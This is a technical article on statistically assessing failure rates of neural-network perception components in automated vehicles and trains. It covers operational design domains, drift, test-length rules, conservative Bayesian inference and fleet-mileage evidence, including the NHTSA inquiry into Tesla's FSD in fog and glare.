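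Risk also depends on the consequences. Missing an object in fog at motorway speed is worse than missing one in an equally foggy car park, so the motorway needs a stricter target and more tests. Schleiß and colleagues relate the required test coverage and confidence to safety integrity levels. This would give the levels a numerical meaning for learned components, which they lack when they are based only on the development process.

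Small areas can also let a car adapt its driving smoothly as it moves between them, instead of changing abruptly at the edge of the domain. *Fuzzy interpretation of operational design domains* (2022) describes this approach and reports an evaluation in simulation. If a car slows down as fog thickens, a late detection does less harm, so the tolerable miss rate in that area rises.

The drawback is the number of areas. Ten features of the surroundings with three values each produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, more than twice the number of people in the pedestrian test (24,650). Herd and colleagues suggest linking the conditions in a hierarchy or treating some features separately. If rain had the same effect by day and by night, for instance, developers could estimate that effect once. But headlights on a wet road may cause errors that neither rain nor darkness causes alone, and an engineer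 who assumes separate effects would overlook them. The number of tests each area needs, which is a statistical question, limits the whole approach.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The weighted sum is correct only if the list of conditions is complete. An omitted condition adds nothing to the calculated failure probability, however dangerous it is. The electric scooters that Abrecht and colleagues describe would have been missing from any list a carmaker drew up before scooters reached the streets.

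Engineers can allow for operating conditions missing from their list by adding a condition called "everything else" and assuming that the network always fails in it. The added failure probability then equals the share of demands that the list doesn't cover. This assumption is safe but demanding, because keeping the addition below 0.0001 requires engineers to show that the list covers more than 99.99 per cent of demands.

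Experts usually write the list of operating conditions early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the conditions from recorded data, using kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two data points are. Recorded data may include combinations of conditions that no expert thought of. A new kind of object, such as a scooter, won't appear in the data until someone has filmed one, but a system that measures similarity might detect that the scene is unlike those already recorded.

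The categories people choose may also differ from the conditions that affect a network's performance. An expert will list rain and fog, but the network may be unaffected by light rain and fail when a low sun shines on a wet road. Dividing the data by weather alone would then spread these failures over several groups, making each look slightly worse than it should without revealing the cause.

### Leaving the domain without noticing

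Developers can avoid a weak condition by excluding it from the operational design domain. In the two-condition example, a system that never ran in bad conditions would have a miss probability of 0.0001. Watson and colleagues give another example in their second experiment, which simulates a model race car that steers by lidar. The car's risk of failure is 33.8 per cent over four left turns, 6.9 per cent over four right turns and zero on straight track. They suggest that the car might be acceptable on a clockwise circuit but needs more work before it runs anticlockwise.

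A car restricted to good conditions has to recognise bad ones, such as fog, while driving into them. If 1 per cent of demands occur in bad conditions and the system recognises nine tenths of these in time to stop or hand over control, the overall miss probability falls from 0.0011 to about 0.0002. If it recognises only half, the probability falls to about 0.0006. The safety claim for a restricted domain therefore depends partly on the detector and partly on how reliably the system recognises the edge of that domain.

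The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety agency, is investigating a function of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system that is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. The system perceives the road through cameras alone. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system, and drivers have to remain in control, as TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* notes.

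NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after a Tesla with the system engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports four crashes at that point. NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, its highest level of investigation, covering nine crashes and 3,203,754 vehicles. According to the agency's report, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the system in the reviewed crashes failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In some of them, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the function after the fatal crash, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

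The agency hasn't announced a conclusion in any of these reports. In July 2026 it was still collecting evidence, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays reporting from the American site Electrek. It had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due 12 August, including one about an internal document on radar.

An engineer can't calculate a failure rate from nine crashes without knowing how often these cars drove in fog or glare with the system engaged, and how often the warning came in time. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because the agency believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. The investigation does show that a warning function can fail in the same conditions as the perception it monitors, since both depend on the same cameras.

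### Drift and run-time updating

Conditions also change after a system enters service. A taxi company may expand into a rainier city, a lens may get scratched, or road workers may start wearing a new kind of jacket. Engineers call such gradual changes drift. Some change how often each condition occurs, while others change the probability of failure within a condition.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method responds slowly to drift, because old evidence never loses weight in its counts. Suppose a detector misses 100 of its first 10,000 obstacles, and a scratched lens then raises its miss rate from 1 to 5 per cent. After another 1,000 obstacles, the count is 150 misses in 11,000, or 1.4 per cent. An estimate from only the latest 1,000 obstacles would be close to the true 5 per cent but would have a larger random error.

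*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) deliberately gives recent failures more weight. The method attaches a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold, to a claim in the safety argument. The paper's example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the network found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall of 95.7 per cent. While the simulated car drives, a monitor checks ten images at a time and records a violation for every image in which the network misses at least half of the nearby cones.

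Confidence in the claim rises a little after a group of images without violations and falls immediately after any violation, in proportion to the evidence of violations in that group. Adding nine good images and one bad one to the test counts instead would only change the figure from 95.7 to 95.6 per cent, too small a change to notice. Herd and Heinemann state that their rule departs from the standard Bayesian calculation because they want a prompt reaction more than an exact probability.

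The rule is reasonable for an alarm, but its output isn't a failure rate that an engineer could put in a fault tree. The starting value is based on a count of cones, but the updates are based on counts of images. A network that missed four of every ten cones in every image would never reach the threshold of one half, so confidence in it would keep rising.

The monitor also needs the true number of cones. The simulator supplies this number, but on a real road it is unknown. A car could estimate it by comparing the camera with another sensor, or by checking earlier images once it is closer and the cones are clearer, but the estimate would omit any cone that the car never detects. The method also assumes that successive groups of images are independent, which is unlikely when they show the same roadworks moments apart.

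Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, monitor operating conditions instead of errors, so they do not need to know the correct answers. For a self-parking car, they use a fault tree to trace the hazard of overlooking a pedestrian back to measurable causes. They give each cause numerical bands, such as visibility below 60 metres for the thickest fog and more than 0.77 centimetres of rain per hour for heavy rain. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network. While driving, the car enters the current weather, light and speed into the network, which calculates how much confidence to place in the detector.

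This is closer to using the weighted sum in real time, with the current condition in place of the average. Its quality depends on the probabilities in the tables, which experts normally supply at first and data can later refine. It also depends on the car measuring the weather correctly, so misjudged conditions are still a problem.

Refining the domain's boundaries from data can produce implausible ones. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used an algorithm to learn the boundaries from simulated drives. One of the resulting rules applies in heavy rain at more than 57 kilometres per hour. If its fog value means visibility in metres, as in their list of bands, the rule places the car inside the domain when visibility is below about 2,600 metres and outside when it is better. An engineer would be unlikely to choose such a boundary, and a reviewer should treat it as a sign of too few simulated drives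 or an error in the data.

### After retraining

When confidence falls and stays low, Herd and Heinemann suggest collecting new data for the weak condition and retraining the network. Retraining may well improve the network, but it can also change any of its answers. Road evidence from the old network, even a record of ten million successful demands, therefore doesn't transfer to the retrained one.

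After retraining a network, developers can keep the shares in the weighted sum, because these describe roads and weather, but they have to measure every failure probability again. They can do this with images stored from earlier drives, but if they used the foggy images for training, they need other foggy images for testing. If they move the same network to another city without retraining it, they have to count the conditions again but can keep the failure probabilities, provided that fog or darkness there resembles what they tested.

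Whether a retrained network is better than the old version may depend on how often its operator encounters bad conditions. Suppose that retraining halves the miss rate in bad conditions from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, but raises it in good conditions from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. For an operator with 1 per cent of demands in bad conditions, the overall miss probability falls from 0.0011 to 0.0008. For an operator with 0.1 per cent, it rises from 0.0002 to 0.00035.

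## How much evidence a failure-rate claim needs

A developer needs a long test to support the claim that a retrained network misses only 3 obstacles in 10,000. In a test with 10,000 obstacles, such a network would miss three on average, but in about one test out of twenty it would miss none, and anyone who saw only that test might think the network was perfect.

### Testing without a failure

The simplest rule for the length of a test starts from this possibility. If a network misses each obstacle with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through n obstacles without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester chooses n so that this chance is only 5 per cent:

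(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3/p.

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 demands without a single miss.

A 95 per cent confidence level means that a network with a failure rate above the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The probability that a network that has passed meets the limit may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely the network was to meet the limit before the test.

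A network that meets the claim can still fail the test. One that misses exactly 1 obstacle in 10,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, and one that misses 1 in 100,000 has a 74 per cent chance. A network therefore needs a miss rate about ten times lower than the claimed rate to have a reasonable chance of passing. A test that allows some misses has to be longer.

| Misses allowed in the test | Demands needed to support 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence |
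|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

When the claimed failure rate is very low, a few labelling errors can decide the result of a test. If the limit is one miss per 10,000 obstacles, a network exactly at the limit would miss three of 30,000 on average. If the labellers overlooked the same three, the tester would count no misses.

### Rare conditions

Under this rule, a claim that has to hold in a rare condition needs much more operating time. If fog makes up 0.1 per cent of use, getting 30,000 demands in fog through normal operation takes about 30 million demands overall. A car that meets ten pedestrians an hour would need three million hours of driving to reach that total. The hypothetical train, which meets one obstacle in a thousand hours, would need 30 billion hours.

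Developers can send cars out on foggy days and collect only the 30,000 demands they need, instead of waiting for fog to occur in its natural proportion. They then weight the result by fog's share of use, which they have to measure separately. The fog they record also has to resemble the fog in which the system will run, so 30,000 pedestrians from a single foggy week in one town would be a poor sample.

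The amount of evidence needed also depends on whether the limit applies to each condition or only to the average. If the overall limit is 1 in 10,000 and fog makes up 0.1 per cent of demands, a miss rate of 5 per cent in fog uses half of the limit. By the same rule, 60 demands in fog without a miss would support that rate. The 30 million demands are necessary only if the developer claims that the network is as reliable in fog as elsewhere.

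### Pai's 26,393 samples

Pai calculates a sample size for a different purpose. His network may miss a No Entry sign in one image out of ten, so testers will see plenty of misses and have to measure their frequency accurately. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average over a sample is far from the true average:

η ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²).

Here η is the number of independent samples, ε is the largest error the tester will tolerate, and δ is the permitted chance of a larger error. Pai sets δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.012, which is half the gap between the miss rates permitted in the test and in use. These values give 26,393 samples.

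Pai calls this number pessimistic because the inequality holds for any bounded quantity, whatever its distribution. It therefore allows for the widest possible scatter, which occurs when half the answers are wrong. Results scatter less when the miss rate is near 10 per cent. As an alternative, he suggests the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, which gives about 6,800 samples with his values for ε and δ. With either method, halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample.

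Pai's samples have to be independent. If the twelve images of a sign are completely dependent on each other, the tester needs 26,393 different signs, or different encounters with them, instead of about 2,200.

Testers can check the system's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 directly by treating each sign encounter as one trial. The failure-free rule requires about 15,000 encounters without a missed sign, or 7,500 flights with two signs each. This test requires no assumption about how the twelve images depend on each other, but the encounters must be independent and representative.

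### Hours of operation and integrity levels

For a component that operates continuously, the same reasoning gives a number of failure-free test hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of no failures in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5 per cent when t is about 3/λ. Applying this rule to the IEC 61508 bands for frequent or continuous use gives these test lengths.

| Level | Failure-free hours to show the upper limit of the band | Failure-free hours to show the lower limit |
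|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 3 billion |

The least demanding entry, 300,000 hours, is 34 years of continuous operation. A company could collect that in about four months with 100 vehicles. The 300 million hours for SIL 4 would take 1,000 vehicles 34 years, and the developers couldn't change the software during that time.

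In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that this puts a practical limit on what testing can show. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, summarise the conclusion that some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could give sufficient confidence on its own. The limit applies to any software, but it is harder to overcome for neural networks, which lack most of the other evidence that engineers use for conventional software.

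Suppose an observer starts by regarding every value of a failure probability as equally likely. After n demands without a failure, the observer should put the chance of another m demands without a failure at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 30,000 successes, the chance of another 30,000 is about one half. On this evidence alone, the observer can't be confident about a period much longer than the test.

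### Sampling the network's own classes

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, who designed the freight-train detector, propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem. The usual example of this problem is working out how many packets of cereal a child must buy to get every picture card in a set. In the test, each packet corresponds to an image of an obstacle, and each card corresponds to a class of images that the network treats alike.

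Gleirscher and colleagues first find the classes, using a published method that approximates the network with smooth functions. Two images that the network reports as obstacles belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other while the network's output stays the same. For a channel with conventional software, a class contains the images that follow the same path through the program.

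Testers then draw images at random from a large database of obstacles on tracks until every class has appeared at least once. If many images fit no class, the developers retrain the network and start again. The expected number of draws is

E(X) = ∫ (1 − Π (1 − e^(−pᵢx))) dx, integrated from 0 to infinity,

where pᵢ is the probability that an image belongs to class i, and Π multiplies the terms for all classes. If images arrived at random at an average of one per second, the product would be the probability that all the classes had appeared after x seconds.

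With 100 equally common classes, covering every class takes about 519 draws on average. Testers need more draws than that to be confident of covering them all, so they repeat the drawing procedure many times and choose a number of draws that was enough in nearly all of the runs.

In the last step, Gleirscher and colleagues suppose that there is one more class, with a small probability p_u, made up of obstacles the network overlooks. They calculate how many draws would probably reveal it and extend the test accordingly. If no such obstacle appears, they conclude, at the chosen level of confidence, that the list of classes is complete.

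They recommend this test because plain sampling needs too many images when the residual error is small. They cite an estimate of about 10¹³ images for an error probability of 10⁻¹². But the hypothetical class also requires many images when it is rare. If p_u is 1 in 10,000, testers need 30,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one member, as in the failure-free rule. The classes therefore don't reduce the number of images needed to exclude a rare kind of miss, but testers can use them to check whether the sample has exercised everything the network already recognises, which they couldn't do with a simple count of misses.

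The test also depends heavily on the database. Testers can sample only obstacles that someone has photographed. p_u refers to how often a kind of obstacle appears in the database rather than on the railway. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that a sufficiently large database exists and that its images can be sampled independently. They give no number of classes or images for a real network, and they leave a detailed cost estimate to later work.

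The design may not need the method for a single channel. Each channel may miss 4 per cent of obstacles, and testers can measure a rate that high by counting. If they find 400 misses among 10,000 independent obstacles, the 95 per cent range is about 3.6 to 4.4 per cent. They would struggle to measure how often several modules miss the same obstacle simultaneously, because that event is rare.

### Weighting small cells by use

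In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), led from the University of Liverpool, try to learn more from each image by also testing slightly altered versions of it. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate a failure probability for each cell, and weight it by how often inputs from that cell occur. This gives the same kind of weighted sum as for weather conditions, but with far smaller groups. They intend the sum to be used for a basic event in a fault tree.

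They demonstrate the method on a problem from Siemens Mobility, much like the challenge that Braband and Schäbe describe, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes. It has four steps:

1. Find the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, here 0.004013, and make the cells slightly smaller than that. With sides of 0.004, the square has 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells. Each cell should then contain only one true class.
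2. Estimate how often inputs fall into each cell by smoothing the density of the recorded data points.
3. Draw random points in each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the products, and calculate an upper bound from their uncertainties.

Dong and colleagues also apply the method to two other artificial data sets, one sparse and one dense.

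| Data set | Errors on ordinary test data | Failure probability from the cells | Reported 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

A safety engineer has reason to be suspicious of these results. The method assumes that the data represent actual use, which makes the ordinary test error an estimate of the failure probability. But for the sparse data, the upper bound on that probability is only about a tenth of the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer.

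The way the method labels empty cells may also explain the gap between the two error rates. The true class of a cell with no recorded data is unknown, so the method uses the network's own majority answer. Suppose the network answers "left" for 980 of 1,000 points in an empty cell and "right" for the other 20. The method records an error rate of 2 per cent, but if the true class is "right", the real rate is 98 per cent. This step assumes that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, which is what a tester would want to check. The gap is smallest for the dense data, as one would expect if empty cells cause it.

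The paper's upper bounds follow from its formula only if the values it lists as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound for the Siemens problem should be about 0.9 per cent instead of 0.49.

Camera images have too many dimensions for such a grid. An image with 256 × 256 pixels and three colours consists of 196,608 numbers, and dividing each into two ranges would produce 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image into a few numbers (eight for a simulated underwater vehicle) and use these to estimate how common such images are. They then test noisy versions of randomly selected recorded images and average the error rates, giving more weight to images that are more common in use.

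This makes the calculation feasible, but it covers only images that differ slightly from recorded ones. Adding noise to a photograph of a stop sign produces grainy versions of that photograph, but it doesn't show the sign from another angle or behind a branch. The method measures the effect of small disturbances well, which can be useful. On a real ground vehicle that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, training the network to resist disturbances reduced its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the network less reliable overall.

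### Starting with partial confidence

The failure-free rule leaves out everything engineers knew before the test, which Bayesian inference includes. Engineers describe how plausible each possible failure probability is, in a prior distribution, and then update it with the test results. However, hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution, and when a test contains few or no failures, the choice of prior can determine the answer.

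Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most ε". Many distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion and uses it. For n demands without a failure, the resulting confidence that the failure probability is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

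Here θ is the engineer's initial confidence that the system meets the goal ε, which must be stricter than the requirement p. In the worst case, a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one only just misses the requirement, so the two are as hard as possible to tell apart.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply the formula to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the failure-free rule, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe. Engineers who are already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers need 69 million miles, while engineers who are only 10 per cent confident of this need 476 million.

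The formula gives these test lengths for a detector with a required miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in a million.

| Initial confidence that the goal is met | Demands without a miss for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | none |

The last row shows that the reduction in testing comes from the engineer's initial confidence. An engineer who is already 95 per cent confident needs no test, so the claim depends entirely on the evidence for that confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, separate from the learned software, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. That may work for a whole car, but a detector considered alone has no such subsystem.

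Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, look for prior evidence of reliability in how the network was developed. They divide its error into errors that no classifier could avoid (for example, because people disagree about the correct label), errors due to the network's architecture, and errors left over from training. Careful development should reduce the last two, ideally to zero, which would give engineers some initial confidence. Dong and colleagues present their cell-based model as another source of prior knowledge. Neither proposal justifies enough initial confidence for a typical detector. If a network misses 2 per cent of objects in ordinary tests, no developer can justify being 90 per cent confident that it misses only one in a million.

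A single failure also greatly increases the evidence the method requires. In the cars example, a stricter requirement of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles would need about 190 million miles without a fatality, starting from 90 per cent confidence. After one fatality, it would need 3.9 billion miles, because the worst case changes. A system that met the goal might be so safe that a fatality would be almost impossible, so a single fatality is strong evidence that the system does not meet the goal.

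Confidence in one software version doesn't transfer easily to the next either. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality before its software is retrained. They calculate that if the engineers are 99 per cent confident the new version is no worse, they need another 19 million miles. If they are only 80 per cent confident, they need 170 million, more than the original version needed. This is because they started with strong confidence in the old version's design, whereas their only initial support for the new one is the belief that it is no worse.

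All of these calculations treat demands or miles as independent. Zhao, Banks and colleagues report a belief that this assumption hardly matters when failures are rare or absent, but they call for further study. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that it can matter a great deal. In its model, the probability of a failure depends on whether the previous demand failed, as it would for a car that makes several mistakes in a row after driving into fog. This lets the engineer express some doubt about independence before the test.

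In some of their scenarios, a test without failures gives less confidence than one with a few. If failures come in clusters, a long run of successes may only mean that the system hasn't yet met the conditions in which it fails. A few isolated failures would be evidence against clustering. Their analysis also shows that an engineer with too little initial confidence shouldn't start such a test, because even favourable results will eventually reduce confidence that the system is reliable enough.

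### Running the network without control

Developers can collect demands more cheaply in shadow mode, where they freeze the network, run it in ordinary vehicles and compare its outputs with what was there. Herd and colleagues have this source of data in mind for their estimates by weather.

If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and meet ten pedestrians in that time, the network gets 100,000 demands a day, or 30 million in 300 days. A condition that makes up 0.1 per cent of use would account for 30,000 of those. The network's misses put no one at risk because it doesn't control the car.

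People can't label 30 million encounters, so the car has to check the network against another source, such as a lidar or the driver's reactions. The count then omits anyone whom both the network and the other source miss. If the network misses 1 in 1,000 and the other source catches four fifths of these misses, the measured rate is 0.8 in 1,000. That error is small, but it grows if the two tend to miss the same people. If the other source catches only a tenth of the misses, the measured rate is a tenth of the true rate, and more driving won't correct it.

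Passive data also reflect how a human drives. A careful driver slows down in fog and keeps to the middle of the lane, so the network receives images from a slow, well-placed car. Once the network controls the vehicle, its errors can steer the vehicle into positions where it detects objects less reliably, as happened with the taxiing aircraft. The recorded miss rate is therefore most useful for objects that look much the same whoever is driving.

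Zhao, Banks and colleagues describe a more gradual approach, in which an operator first runs a system under restrictions and relaxes them as confidence grows. For example, a train could begin at walking pace on a fenced line, where a missed obstacle would do little harm. This produces evidence from the system's own behaviour, but each relaxation changes the operational profile, so evidence from earlier stages only partly supports the next.

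### What fleet mileage can show

Companies that operate automated cars often publish the total distance driven. Zhao, Salako and colleagues put Waymo's total in 2020 at more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Twenty million miles without a fatality would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fatal events occur less than about once in 6.7 million miles, a limit about 14 times the human rate. Showing that the rate is no higher than the human rate would take 275 million miles without a fatality, and more if one occurred. The simulated distance would be more than enough, but only if simulated pedestrians were as hard to recognise as real ones.

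Mileage is much weaker evidence about a perception component than about the car. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without killing anyone, at an average of 25 miles an hour and with ten pedestrian encounters an hour. By the failure-free rule, the rate of fatal errors is at most about 3 in 110 million encounters. If one in 10,000 overlooked pedestrians dies, the fleet could have overlooked up to about 30,000 pedestrians, or 1 in 3,700. If one in 1,000 dies, the upper limit is 1 in 37,000. The limit therefore depends on the fraction of overlooked pedestrians who die, which nobody has measured.

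The camera network may miss far more pedestrians than the car as a whole. If other sensors catch 99 per cent of the pedestrians the network misses, the fleet's record would be compatible with a network that misses 1 in 37, or 2.7 per cent. An engineer who applied the figure of 1 in 3,700 to the same network in a car without those sensors would underestimate its miss rate by a factor of 100.

When a test driver takes over before a collision, accident statistics similarly omit the event, even if the detector failed completely. Companies also record these takeovers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider extrapolating from a decline in takeovers useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims.

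A published total may also combine several cities, each with its own operational profile, and several software versions. If a hundred million miles are divided equally among ten retrained networks, there are ten million miles of evidence for each, unless the company can show that every version was at least as good as the one before.

The recordings from a fleet's mileage are more useful for assessing a component than the mileage total. They can show how often cars meet pedestrians, fog or low sun, and developers can reuse them to test a retrained network. Fleet data can also refute a failure-rate claim much faster than they can confirm one. If a detector is claimed to miss one pedestrian in a million and the recordings contain five confirmed misses in 100,000 independent encounters, the claim is almost certainly false.
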